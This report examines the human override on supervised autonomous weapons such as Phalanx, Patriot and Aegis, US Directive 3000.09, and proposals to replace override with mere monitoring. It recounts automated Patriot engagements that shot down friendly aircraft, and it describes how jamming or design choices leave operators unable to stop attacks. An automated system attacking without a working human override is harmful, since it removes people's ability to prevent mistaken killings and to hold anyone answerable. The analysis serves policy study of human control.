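# The human override on supervised autonomous weapons and the case for replacing it with monitoring

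## Supervised autonomous weapons and the operator's place

A supervised autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Warships have carried such weapons since about 1980, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles, and armies now use similar weapons on land. The person stops the weapon with the override, a term for several controls that do anything from forbidding a single shot to switching the weapon off. Some designers and military planners would remove the override and have the person only watch.

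### One attack by a ship's gun

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars and computer, mounted on most large American warships. It is a close-in weapon, meaning it shoots at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021), the first one went aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a private reference page, reports that 22 navies had about 900 of them by early 2007.

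An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target, from the choice of the target to the effect of the attack. The machine starts working before that choice. When a missile flies at a ship whose Phalanx is in automatic mode, for example, the search radar detects it while sweeping the sky and sea around the ship. A person can do little at this point except add information from other sources, such as that one of the ship's own helicopters is due back from that direction.

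The weapon then tracks the missile, measuring its movement from moment to moment. The operator can follow along at a control panel, either near the gun or in the Combat Information Center, the compartment from which the crew directs the fight. Next, the computer classifies the object as a threat or not. A person may have more to offer at this step, because an image can sometimes show what an object is when the radar return is unclear. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, says the current version of the gun has an infrared camera and control stations that let operators track targets by eye and identify them before the gun engages.

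The computer then picks which threat to shoot at, since several may be in the air at once. In automatic control, a version that entered service in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps. No one has to approve the choice, but the operator can use a manual override to disengage the gun from a target, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated US Navy training text.

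Then the gun fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, a rate that empties its full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 20 seconds. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer compares them to correct the aim. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* calls this closed-loop fire control. The operator can stop the firing but cannot recall rounds already in the air. Finally, the weapon assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. A person can also check the result and intervene if the gun keeps shooting at a target that is no longer a threat.

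The operator may not have touched the controls at any point. According to NavWeaps, the watch on later versions may consist of a single crew member at a monitoring station.

### In, on and out of the loop

The Phalanx also has a manual mode. The same hardware searches, tracks and classifies as before, but then it displays "recommend fire" and waits for the operator to fire the gun. If the operator does nothing, the gun does not fire, whereas in automatic mode it would.

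That question is the simplest way to distinguish three phrases used throughout the debate. The "loop" in each is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

| Where the person is | If the person does nothing | What the person can do about this engagement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon holds fire | Approve the shot | Phalanx in manual mode |
| On the loop | The weapon fires | Stop it | Phalanx in automatic mode |
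| Out of the loop | The weapon fires | Nothing | A drone that picks and attacks targets after losing its radio link |

When a person is in the loop, the weapon does not fire until that person consents. A person on the loop does not consent to the particular shot, and the weapon fires unless the person stops it. A person out of the loop may have made decisions beforehand, such as where and when to switch the weapon on, but cannot affect an attack under way.

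If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off from the weapon, a weapon that needs consent to fire will not shoot at a real missile, and the ship may be hit. With the operator on the loop, the weapon fires unless it is stopped, so the same failure lets a mistaken shot go ahead and may destroy a friendly aircraft. Choosing between the two arrangements therefore partly means choosing which error to risk when the operator fails.

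A person's position therefore depends on the system's mode of operation, which a crew can change with a switch. The same is true of larger systems. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links the radars, guns, missiles and decoys on some of its ships, can run in an advisory mode that displays "recommend engage". In automatic mode, according to the same training text, it can fire the weapons and launch the decoys itself.

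### What US policy means by "autonomous"

American policy instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

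Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends heavily on the meaning of "select". The department uses the word to mean identifying a particular target or group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks, and not just a type of target. If an officer sends out a weapon to attack any tank of a given model that it comes across, the officer has not selected a target in this sense, so the weapon is autonomous.

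A semi-autonomous weapon can still find and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize the ones the operator selects, time the shot and home in. A missile that steers itself to a ship after launch is semi-autonomous if a person picked that ship, even if nobody can call the missile back. "Semi-autonomous" and "in the loop" are therefore not quite synonyms, though people often pair them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised ones with a human on the loop and fully autonomous ones with a human out of it. This guide is useful, but it can hide the fact that the department also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even though it has an override.

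Neither definition mentions machine learning, the technique of training software on examples that is behind most of what people now call AI. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Allen, 2022) illustrates this with the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match. Ordinary software is enough for that, as it was for the first Phalanx. Conversely, a weapon could use machine learning to recognise tanks and still be semi-autonomous if a person chose each tank. The US military is not publicly known to use any of the most capable general-purpose AI models inside autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous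 Weapon Systems*, a 2026 brief on the AI company Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models.

Contrary to another common belief, US policy does not require a human in the loop. In 2021 Marc Pelini, an army colonel working on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement. Allen replies that Pelini "is simply wrong" and that the department has no such rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was still correcting officials who cited the supposed rule. The department requires a weapon's design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by those who command and operate it. It does not say that the appropriate level is consent, or even that every autonomous weapon must have a supervisor.

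These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the secretary in a letter that month what would offset the risks if a hurried revision limited the human judgement of commanders and operators. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline.

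### From missiles to drones

Supervised autonomy began with missile defence, mainly because crews had so little time to respond. According to the Navy's training text, a crew has less than a minute between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it, and must make every decision in that time. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from one of the Navy's weapons laboratories, describes the purpose of close-in guns as responding automatically, faster than humans can react.

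Speed was probably not the only thing that made the arrangement acceptable. A missile has nobody aboard. It is heading for the ship, which makes its purpose easier to infer than that of a vehicle on a road. The gun is effective only to about a kilometre and a half, often over open water, and the people who would die if it failed to fire are on the same ship as the person supervising it. (Aircraft are a harder case, since the Phalanx engages those too and they do have people aboard.)

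The first version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, reflects much of this. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets other than humans when defending crewed vessels and occupied bases locally against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that the defence cannot treat them one by one. Weapons within these bounds do not need the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before use. A House bill of July 2026 draws a similar line. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon but exempts missile defence, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports.

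The weapons have since moved into places where fewer of those conditions hold. In 2004 the US Army's chief of staff asked for a better way to protect troops in Iraq from rockets and mortars, and the first two land-based versions of the Phalanx had arrived there by May 2005. To lower the risk to civilians and friendly forces, the Army gave them explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight instead of the Navy's solid tungsten ones. The naval version first installed in 1999 can also attack small boats, helicopters and drones. By 2006, South Korean developers had built prototypes of the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea, where the targets would be people. The project is secret, so the number of units in place is unknown.

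The Department of Defense's 2023 directive also widened the American exemption to cover networked weapons that defend a base from another location and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An operator must still supervise the weapon, and the target must still be materiel rather than a person. But the argument that the weapon must act at once to save the crew doesn't apply to an uncrewed vessel.

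Drones add to the pressure for autonomy in both defense and attack. A group of small drones can recreate the defender's old problem of too many attackers and too little time, much more cheaply for the attacker. "Small unmanned systems are the defining threat of our time," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a November 2026 memo. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". An attacker's drone relies on a radio link, and an enemy who jams it cuts the drone off from anyone who could give or withhold consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the ability to operate without reliable communications as the expected benefit of weapons that need no human control. The 2012 directive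 prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose its own targets if it lost its link.

Military drone programmes are also growing in scale. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027. Many of the drones will presumably be remotely controlled or semi-autonomous, but a force that fields them in large numbers will not have enough people to watch each one closely.

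The department defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators therefore need enough time as well as the right equipment. An operator with a clear screen, good training and a working button may still press it too late to help. That operator looks to be on the loop if judged by what happens when they do nothing, but is out of it if judged by what they can do. Designers could accept this and remove the button, or they could slow or restrict the weapon until the operator can stop it in time. The choice depends on what is lost if the person on the loop can watch the weapon but not stop it.

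## What an override is and what it is for

An override is any control by which a person stops or changes what a weapon is doing on its own. A crew might use one, for example, if a ship's gun in automatic mode mistook the ship's own returning helicopter for a threat. There are five main kinds of override, which work at different moments and prevent different harms, so what a crew would lose depends on which control is removed.

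A veto stops a particular shot before the gun fires. The operator sees that the gun has targeted the helicopter and cancels that engagement, leaving the gun free to shoot at something else. A hold-fire order stops all firing, or all firing of a certain kind (at aircraft coming from the east, for example), until someone lifts it. A captain who expects four helicopters back in the next half hour would probably prefer one hold-fire order to four well-timed vetoes.

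If the weapon were a missile launcher and had already fired, the crew would need an abort, which diverts or destroys the missile in flight. A change of mode stops the weapon from firing on its own but keeps its radar and computer running, so the crew can still fire by giving consent. Full deactivation switches the weapon off. A change of mode is a partial deactivation, since both affect later engagements as well as the current one, but the difference matters to a crew that expects another attack.

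| Control | When it has to come | Harm it can still prevent | What the crew gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Before the weapon fires | This attack on this target | One shot, perhaps at a real threat |
| Hold-fire order | Before the weapon fires | Every mistaken shot the order covers, while it lasts | Defence against whatever the order covers |
| Abort | While the munition can still respond | Damage from a munition already in flight | The munition, and perhaps a hit on a real threat |
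| Change of mode | Before the next mistake | Later mistaken shots that no person approved | Speed |
| Deactivation | Before the next mistake | All later harm from this weapon | The weapon's protection |

The controls with the broadest effect are often the worst at saving the target under attack. Switching off a Phalanx mid-burst does not stop the rounds already in the air. Deactivation is much more useful against a fault that would otherwise recur. A veto can save the helicopter completely, but it does not correct whatever led the computer to pick it.

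### Three purposes

The most familiar reason to keep an override is to catch failures. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. To catch a failure, an operator mainly has to notice that the weapon is misbehaving, without needing to know why. A simple off switch may be enough. If a gun keeps locking on to flocks of birds, for example, the crew can switch it off and call a technician. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

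A weapon can also work as its designers intended and still attack the wrong thing, because the situation calls for judgement that the machine lacks. Patriot, a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, has had this problem. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defences. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's rules for engaging targets came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and Hawley thinks it was reasonable to let the computer run that battle. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to misidentify an aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or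 ambiguous situations unreliably. People have to settle those cases, "if they have the time and expertise to do so".

Sometimes the missing judgement is about the order rather than the target. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The software may recognise every tank correctly, but even better image recognition would not settle whether the commander's approval still covers a lone tank some distance away. A person with a working override could at least stop the attack until someone had asked the commander.

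An override can also keep someone answerable. If an operator could have stopped an attack and did not, an investigator can ask why. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, holds that the commander who authorises force and the operator who launches the weapon remain accountable even when nobody can overrule it afterwards. If that is right, a military can remove the override and still have someone to hold responsible. But that person would be answering for a decision they made before the weapon had found anything to attack, rather than for the attack itself.

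The power to stop a weapon can also expose an operator to undeserved blame, even when it fails to prevent harm. After Patriot shot down an American F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the batteries for not ending the engagement after the missile was launched. The board thought the officer had enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

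The three purposes require different equipment. An off switch beside the weapon may be enough for a recurring fault. Judgement calls require a veto that works on one target at a time and an operator who has information the computer lacks. Answerability requires a record of what the operator saw and when. An argument for removing the override can therefore hold for one purpose but not another. A designer who proves that the software makes fewer identification errors than its operators has a good answer to the worry about failure, but must still explain who decides what to do about the scattered tanks.

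### What a working override needs

A working override needs more than a stop button. The operator must be able to see what the weapon is about to attack, know enough to judge whether it should, and have the time and authority to act. The command must then reach the weapon, and the weapon must carry it out.

The override works only if all six conditions hold at once, so modest weaknesses add up. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the override would work about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). These numbers are illustrative, and the real conditions are unlikely to be independent. For example, an enemy who sends enough missiles to overload the operator may well jam the operator's link too.

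To see what is about to happen, the operator needs to know which object the weapon will attack next and whether it will wait for permission, in addition to what the radar shows. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a requirement to its policy that the controls make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. The 2012 version required only that trained operators could readily understand the controls.

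Giving the operator grounds to judge is harder. If the screen shows only the computer's verdict, such as a symbol that means "hostile missile", the operator can only agree or guess. The operator needs evidence from somewhere else, such as a camera image, a flight plan or a call from another unit. In Hawley's diagram of Patriot's decision cycle, radar detects and classifies an object, then people apply outside information and context. Since 2023, the directive has also required that the relevant personnel be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, connects this requirement with deep learning, a kind of machine learning whose results are often hard to explain.

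The override window runs from the moment the weapon shows what it will attack until nobody can stop the attack. Human response time is how long a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the delay of the link to the weapon. If the response takes longer than the window, the override cannot stop that attack, though it may still prevent the next one. The directive sets no minimum number of seconds.

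Even when the equipment works, an operator may lack the authority to use the override alone. In Patriot's chain of command, an Air Force authority grants permission to engage, a battalion headquarters coordinates several control stations, and the crew in a control station launches the missile. If a crew member had to ask permission up that chain before stopping a shot, they probably couldn't stop it in time. A military can avoid this by letting junior operators stop an engagement on their own, even if only senior officers may start one.

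The command then has to reach the weapon. For a gun on the operator's own ship, it may travel through a few dozen metres of cable, while a distant drone needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. The override also needs protection against intruders, because an enemy who could send a stop command could shut down a ship's defences just before an attack. For reasons like this, the department requires safeguards against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that interference could do.

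Designers settle many of these matters long before an operator uses the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed" once a military has fielded a system. That seems right for displays, sensors and radio links, which are expensive to add later, but authority and training are easier to change.

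### Stop controls on Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis

Patriot has most of the controls in the table. According to Hawley, the system fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

In practice, operators have less influence than this suggests. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can affect how the computer conducts an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode at all. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles, because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. The Army came to rely on automatic mode afterwards, against Hawley's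 advice.

In 2003, after Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, commanders improvised a way to hold fire. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so the computer could not engage a target until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley reports that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement. The arrangement was risky because "Bring your launchers to ready" sounds like an order to prepare, but with the system in automatic mode and a target already on the computer's list, it was in effect an order to fire. The officer who gave that order before the loss of the F-18 meant it only as an order to prepare.

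The Phalanx has no equivalent of Patriot's abort. The operator can disengage the gun from a target, stop its fire or change its mode, and the mode is probably the most important control. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. The operator deliberately gives up the right to consent to each shot for as long as the attack requires, and can take it back afterwards. The operator bases this decision on the situation as a whole, before the gun picks any target.

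Aegis is the combat system that connects the radars, computers and missiles on many US cruisers and destroyers. Like Patriot, it has modes with varying levels of autonomy, according to Scharre. ARI lists it with Patriot and the Phalanx among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Because Aegis ships fire guided missiles, a crew may be able to influence a missile after launch. The Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* refers to an illuminating radar that controls the final phase of one such missile's flight, that of the SM-2. Turning off that radar should make the missile miss, although this is an inference from how the guidance works, not a documented abort procedure.

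Close-in guns often work as part of a larger combat system such as Aegis, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons. The crew may therefore have to know which computer triggered a shot before they can stop it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive uses the word "override" only once, in the glossary. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system "includes, but is not limited to" operator-supervised weapons, which operators can override. The phrase makes clear that the Department of Defense also recognises autonomous weapons with no override. The first version of the directive, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), lacked the words "but is not limited to", though its definition was already broad enough to cover weapons without an override.

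The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur." This limits damage directly and time only indirectly, so a control that works after the first shot can qualify if the damage up to then is acceptable. The department does not define "unacceptable" here. The nearest guide is the entry for an unintended engagement, which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Under that entry, collateral damage is unacceptable when it goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

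The same definition requires that operators be able to end an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the department lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, the definition excludes a weapon that relies on a radio link for its override from counting as operator-supervised, unless the operator can still stop it when the link goes down. The people who approve weapons may not read the definition so literally.

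For weapons in general, the requirements are weaker. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must have clear procedures for trained operators "to activate and deactivate system functions", but these don't necessarily let an operator stop a particular attack. An operator might be able to switch off a launcher's automatic mode but not control a missile it has just fired. The ethical principle about disengaging or deactivating misbehaving systems comes closer to a general right of override, but it covers only AI capabilities, so it may not apply to an older gun that runs on ordinary software. Even for AI, its scope is uncertain. Horowitz describes a hypothetical air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision and that nobody can overrule after launch, and he presents it as consistent with the policy. That makes much more sense if the principle is about withdrawing a faulty type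 of missile from use than if it is about stopping each missile in flight.

This makes some summaries of the policy misleading. Gallego, for example, describes the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but the directive does not guarantee that a person can end every engagement. It does separately require a weapon to end an engagement, or request more input, if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended.

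The directive does give the military a reason to include an override, because defensive weapons that fire at equipment are exempt from senior review only if they are supervised. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and similar approval before fielding. A supervised weapon that went out hunting for tanks would still need the review because it is not defensive, and a defensive gun without an override would need it too. If the Navy rebuilt the Phalanx so that its crew could only watch, the gun would presumably lose its exemption, but it would not be illegal. Senior officials could approve it, or the deputy secretary could waive the review in a case of urgent military need.

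When the department widened the exemption in 2023, it also changed what an operator can do in an emergency. Scharre reads the 2012 text as requiring the weapon to be located with people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 revision dropped that condition, so the military can now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Scharre also finds it odd that the new text exempts weapons protecting crewed bases and ships only when they are responding to time-critical or saturation attacks, but sets no such condition for weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles.

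The department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. That is a fair description of the definitions, which barely changed, but less so of the override. A sailor beside a malfunctioning gun can cut its power as a last resort, while an operator supervising a gun on an uncrewed vessel depends entirely on the communications link. The same definition of supervision therefore now covers a much more fragile kind of control. The pending revision could change these terms again, since the June 2026 memorandum requires "controllability", which CSIS explains as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action.

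### Three harder cases

Suppose a pilot picks out an enemy warship and fires a "fire and forget" missile, whose seeker switches on only as it nears the target. The department counts this missile as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the ship the pilot chose. The pilot consented to the attack, so there was no need for a veto. But circumstances can change during the flight. If a ferry sailed into the seeker's view, only an abort could help, and this missile can't be aborted after launch.

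The imaginary missile in Horowitz's example has no abort either, but it searches for a target after launch, which makes it autonomous. Horowitz compares it to existing radar-guided missiles and sees the difference as a smarter seeker. The difference is larger for the purposes of an override, because the pilot who picked the warship has already supplied some judgement about that particular target. Nobody has judged whatever the searching missile finds, or can do so later. Whether a weapon is autonomous is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it, since a Patriot interceptor in automatic mode is also autonomous and its crew can abort it.

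The distinction between a veto and an abort is less clear for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target. The drone is already in flight when it finds something to attack, so calling off the attack is technically an abort. But calling it off before the dive has the effect of a veto, since the target is safe and the drone can look for another. The useful boundary is therefore the point of no return, which comes late for some drones. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and had to give up control only in the final dive.

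Anduril, an American company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and they can carry out an entire mission autonomously. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator decides whether to engage or abort. The same abort button could serve two purposes, so a buyer would need to ask what the drone does if the operator does nothing. If it waits for a decision, the operator is in the loop and aborting means refusing consent. The button is an override only if the drone would otherwise attack after a few seconds without a response.

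An operator cannot override a weapon when the link is jammed, whatever the designer intended. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course, pick out and prioritise targets, and detonate even after losing the radio signal. Losing the link removed any override, but the drones arguably remained semi-autonomous because people had already chosen what to attack. By contrast, the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia fielded in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved, so jamming its link removes a person's only chance to judge the target.

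The designer has to decide in advance what a drone will do when its link fails. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, jamming disables the override without stopping the weapon. In 2012 the Department of Defense banned semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets after losing their link, but the 2023 version of its policy doesn't include that ban. The practical change may be small, because the newer version exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone built to start picking its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would normally need the review.

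Links can also fail in only one direction. A jammer close to a drone may drown out the commands sent to it while the drone's video still reaches an operator many kilometres away. The operator can then see the target, and may know that it is the wrong one, but cannot stop the attack.

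## What monitoring means and how far it has replaced the override

Military documents use "monitoring" whether or not the operator can stop the weapon, so a promise of "human monitoring" may mean firm control or almost none. The word covers both a sailor who watches a Phalanx in automatic mode with a working control to stop it and an operator who watches a jammed drone dive on the wrong target and cannot stop it.

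### Four arrangements

There are several ways to oversee a gun that guards an air base and picks its own targets among incoming drones. In the arrangement with the most control, the operator sees which object the gun has picked and can veto the shot. In another, the operator learns of a mistaken shot only as it happens, but can still switch off automatic fire before the gun picks something else. In a third, the operator sees the ammunition count, the firing mode and any fault warnings, but not the target. In a fourth, nobody watches during the attack, and the gun stores its video and radar tracks for someone to review afterwards.

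| Arrangement | Harm it can prevent | Harm it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Watching with a veto | This attack, if the operator notices the mistake in time | Mistakes the operator does not notice |
| Power to stop only the next engagement | A repeat of the mistake | The first mistaken attack |
| Watching the weapon's status | Further use of a weapon that reports a fault | An attack on the wrong target by a weapon that reports no fault |
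| Recording for later review | The same mistake on a later mission, once someone has corrected its cause | Any harm on this mission |

Supervision is full only when the person watching can veto the engagement. An abort that works before the munition hits counts as a veto here, since it also saves the target. The other arrangements are monitoring only, because the person cannot stop the engagement under way. Requiring consent falls outside this scale, because a weapon that waits for approval holds fire without anyone having to stop it.

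The requirements of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 fall in several rows of the table. For weapons in general, the directive requires controls that give operators "transparent feedback", so that they can watch the weapon's status, and usually a way to prevent the next attack. Only operator-supervised weapons must meet the standard in the top row.

A weapon can also move down the scale during a fight. The operator at the air base might be able to veto individual shots when two drones approach, but only be able to turn the gun off when there are thirty.

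### The Air Force plan of 2009

Military planners have linked being "on the loop" with monitoring since at least the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). The loop is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard model of how people make decisions in combat. The planners expected computers to complete it in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how the aircraft carried out certain decisions. AI would let aircraft make combat decisions within legal and policy limits without necessarily needing human input.

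The plan kept the override, although that passage alone suggests dropping it. Two paragraphs later, the planners wrote that people would monitor operations while "retaining the ability to override the system" or to change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission. Commanders would set that level by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. Before machines could have lethal autonomy, the planners also required political and military leaders to settle whether machines should have such power, in what circumstances, and who would be responsible for mistakes.

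It is less clear that the veto would work. If an aircraft decides and fires within a microsecond, nobody has time to object, so the override could help only with something slower, such as the flight towards the target, or with the next attack. The planners did not explain how to reconcile machine speed with an instant human override. For the most distant phase, from 2025 to 2047, they foresaw automatic target engagement and a few operators directing swarms. They repeated that people would be able to change the level of autonomy, but did not mention the override again. This may mean little, since the earlier promise seems to cover the whole path.

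The planners wrote that nobody can guarantee a message "will reach the other end", and they wanted crewed aircraft that could strike the same targets if an enemy cut the data links or if leaders lacked the political will for autonomous strikes. Since then, drone makers have often responded to jamming by making drones more autonomous, which lets an attack continue without a link but doesn't preserve the human's ability to override it.

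### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US joint targeting doctrine guides how the armed services find, choose and attack targets and then assess the results. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but has not released it, and Bloomberg revealed the changes on 25 June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine's description of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with today's "human in the loop" systems.

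That phrase leaves open whether a human can stop the attack. Writers who retold Bloomberg's story described the human role in different ways. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, describes AI starting some steps under the "supervision" of a human official. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) has AI acting under human "control". Wondrasek credits commanders with "veto authority" but quotes no words from the doctrine that grant it. Supervision, control and veto authority all suggest that someone can stop the attack, whereas monitoring is compatible with every row of the table. The doctrine therefore can't be placed definitely on the scale unless the unpublished text is more specific.

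"Initiates actions" is just as loose. It covers both software that sends a drone to photograph a suspected missile launcher and software that fires at the launcher, though losing the override matters far more in the second case. According to Amoussou, a defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. But the official was describing the tools in use now, and the disputed phrase is about later ones.

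According to Sputnik, the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. It is unclear whether this claim comes from the doctrine, Bloomberg or Sputnik itself, so it is poor evidence of American intentions. Wondrasek also quotes a warning in the doctrine against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", which suggests an intention to keep humans involved.

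American officials described a similar shift before 2026. At a government symposium, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted it was still possible to keep a person in the loop for every autonomous decision, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions. If he meant "supervised" in its usual Pentagon sense, this move would remove the need for human consent but keep the override.

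In more recent public statements, commanders promise more than that. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance in March 2026 that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, from AI that controls it. These promises are consistent with the April doctrine only if the actions that AI initiates do not include firing.

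### The review of Directive 3000.09

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for the revised directive, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. Work on the forces that would use these weapons has gone faster. Vincent reports that Pentagon leaders issued near-term deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it.

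People disagreed about what the review would do. Small Wars Journal (2026) said it might relax the requirements for human judgement in non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Senator Gallego warned in a letter of unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

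A defence official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. If the department rewrote it to match the official's description, supervised weapons would lose their automatic modes and operators would have to approve every attack. That change seems unlikely, because the review is meant to speed up the use of AI.

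The House Armed Services Committee wants to widen the directive. Its version of the 2027 defence bill proposes covering software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This includes software for planning operations, developing targets, recommending attacks and "weaponeering", which means working out what weapons to use on a target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change".

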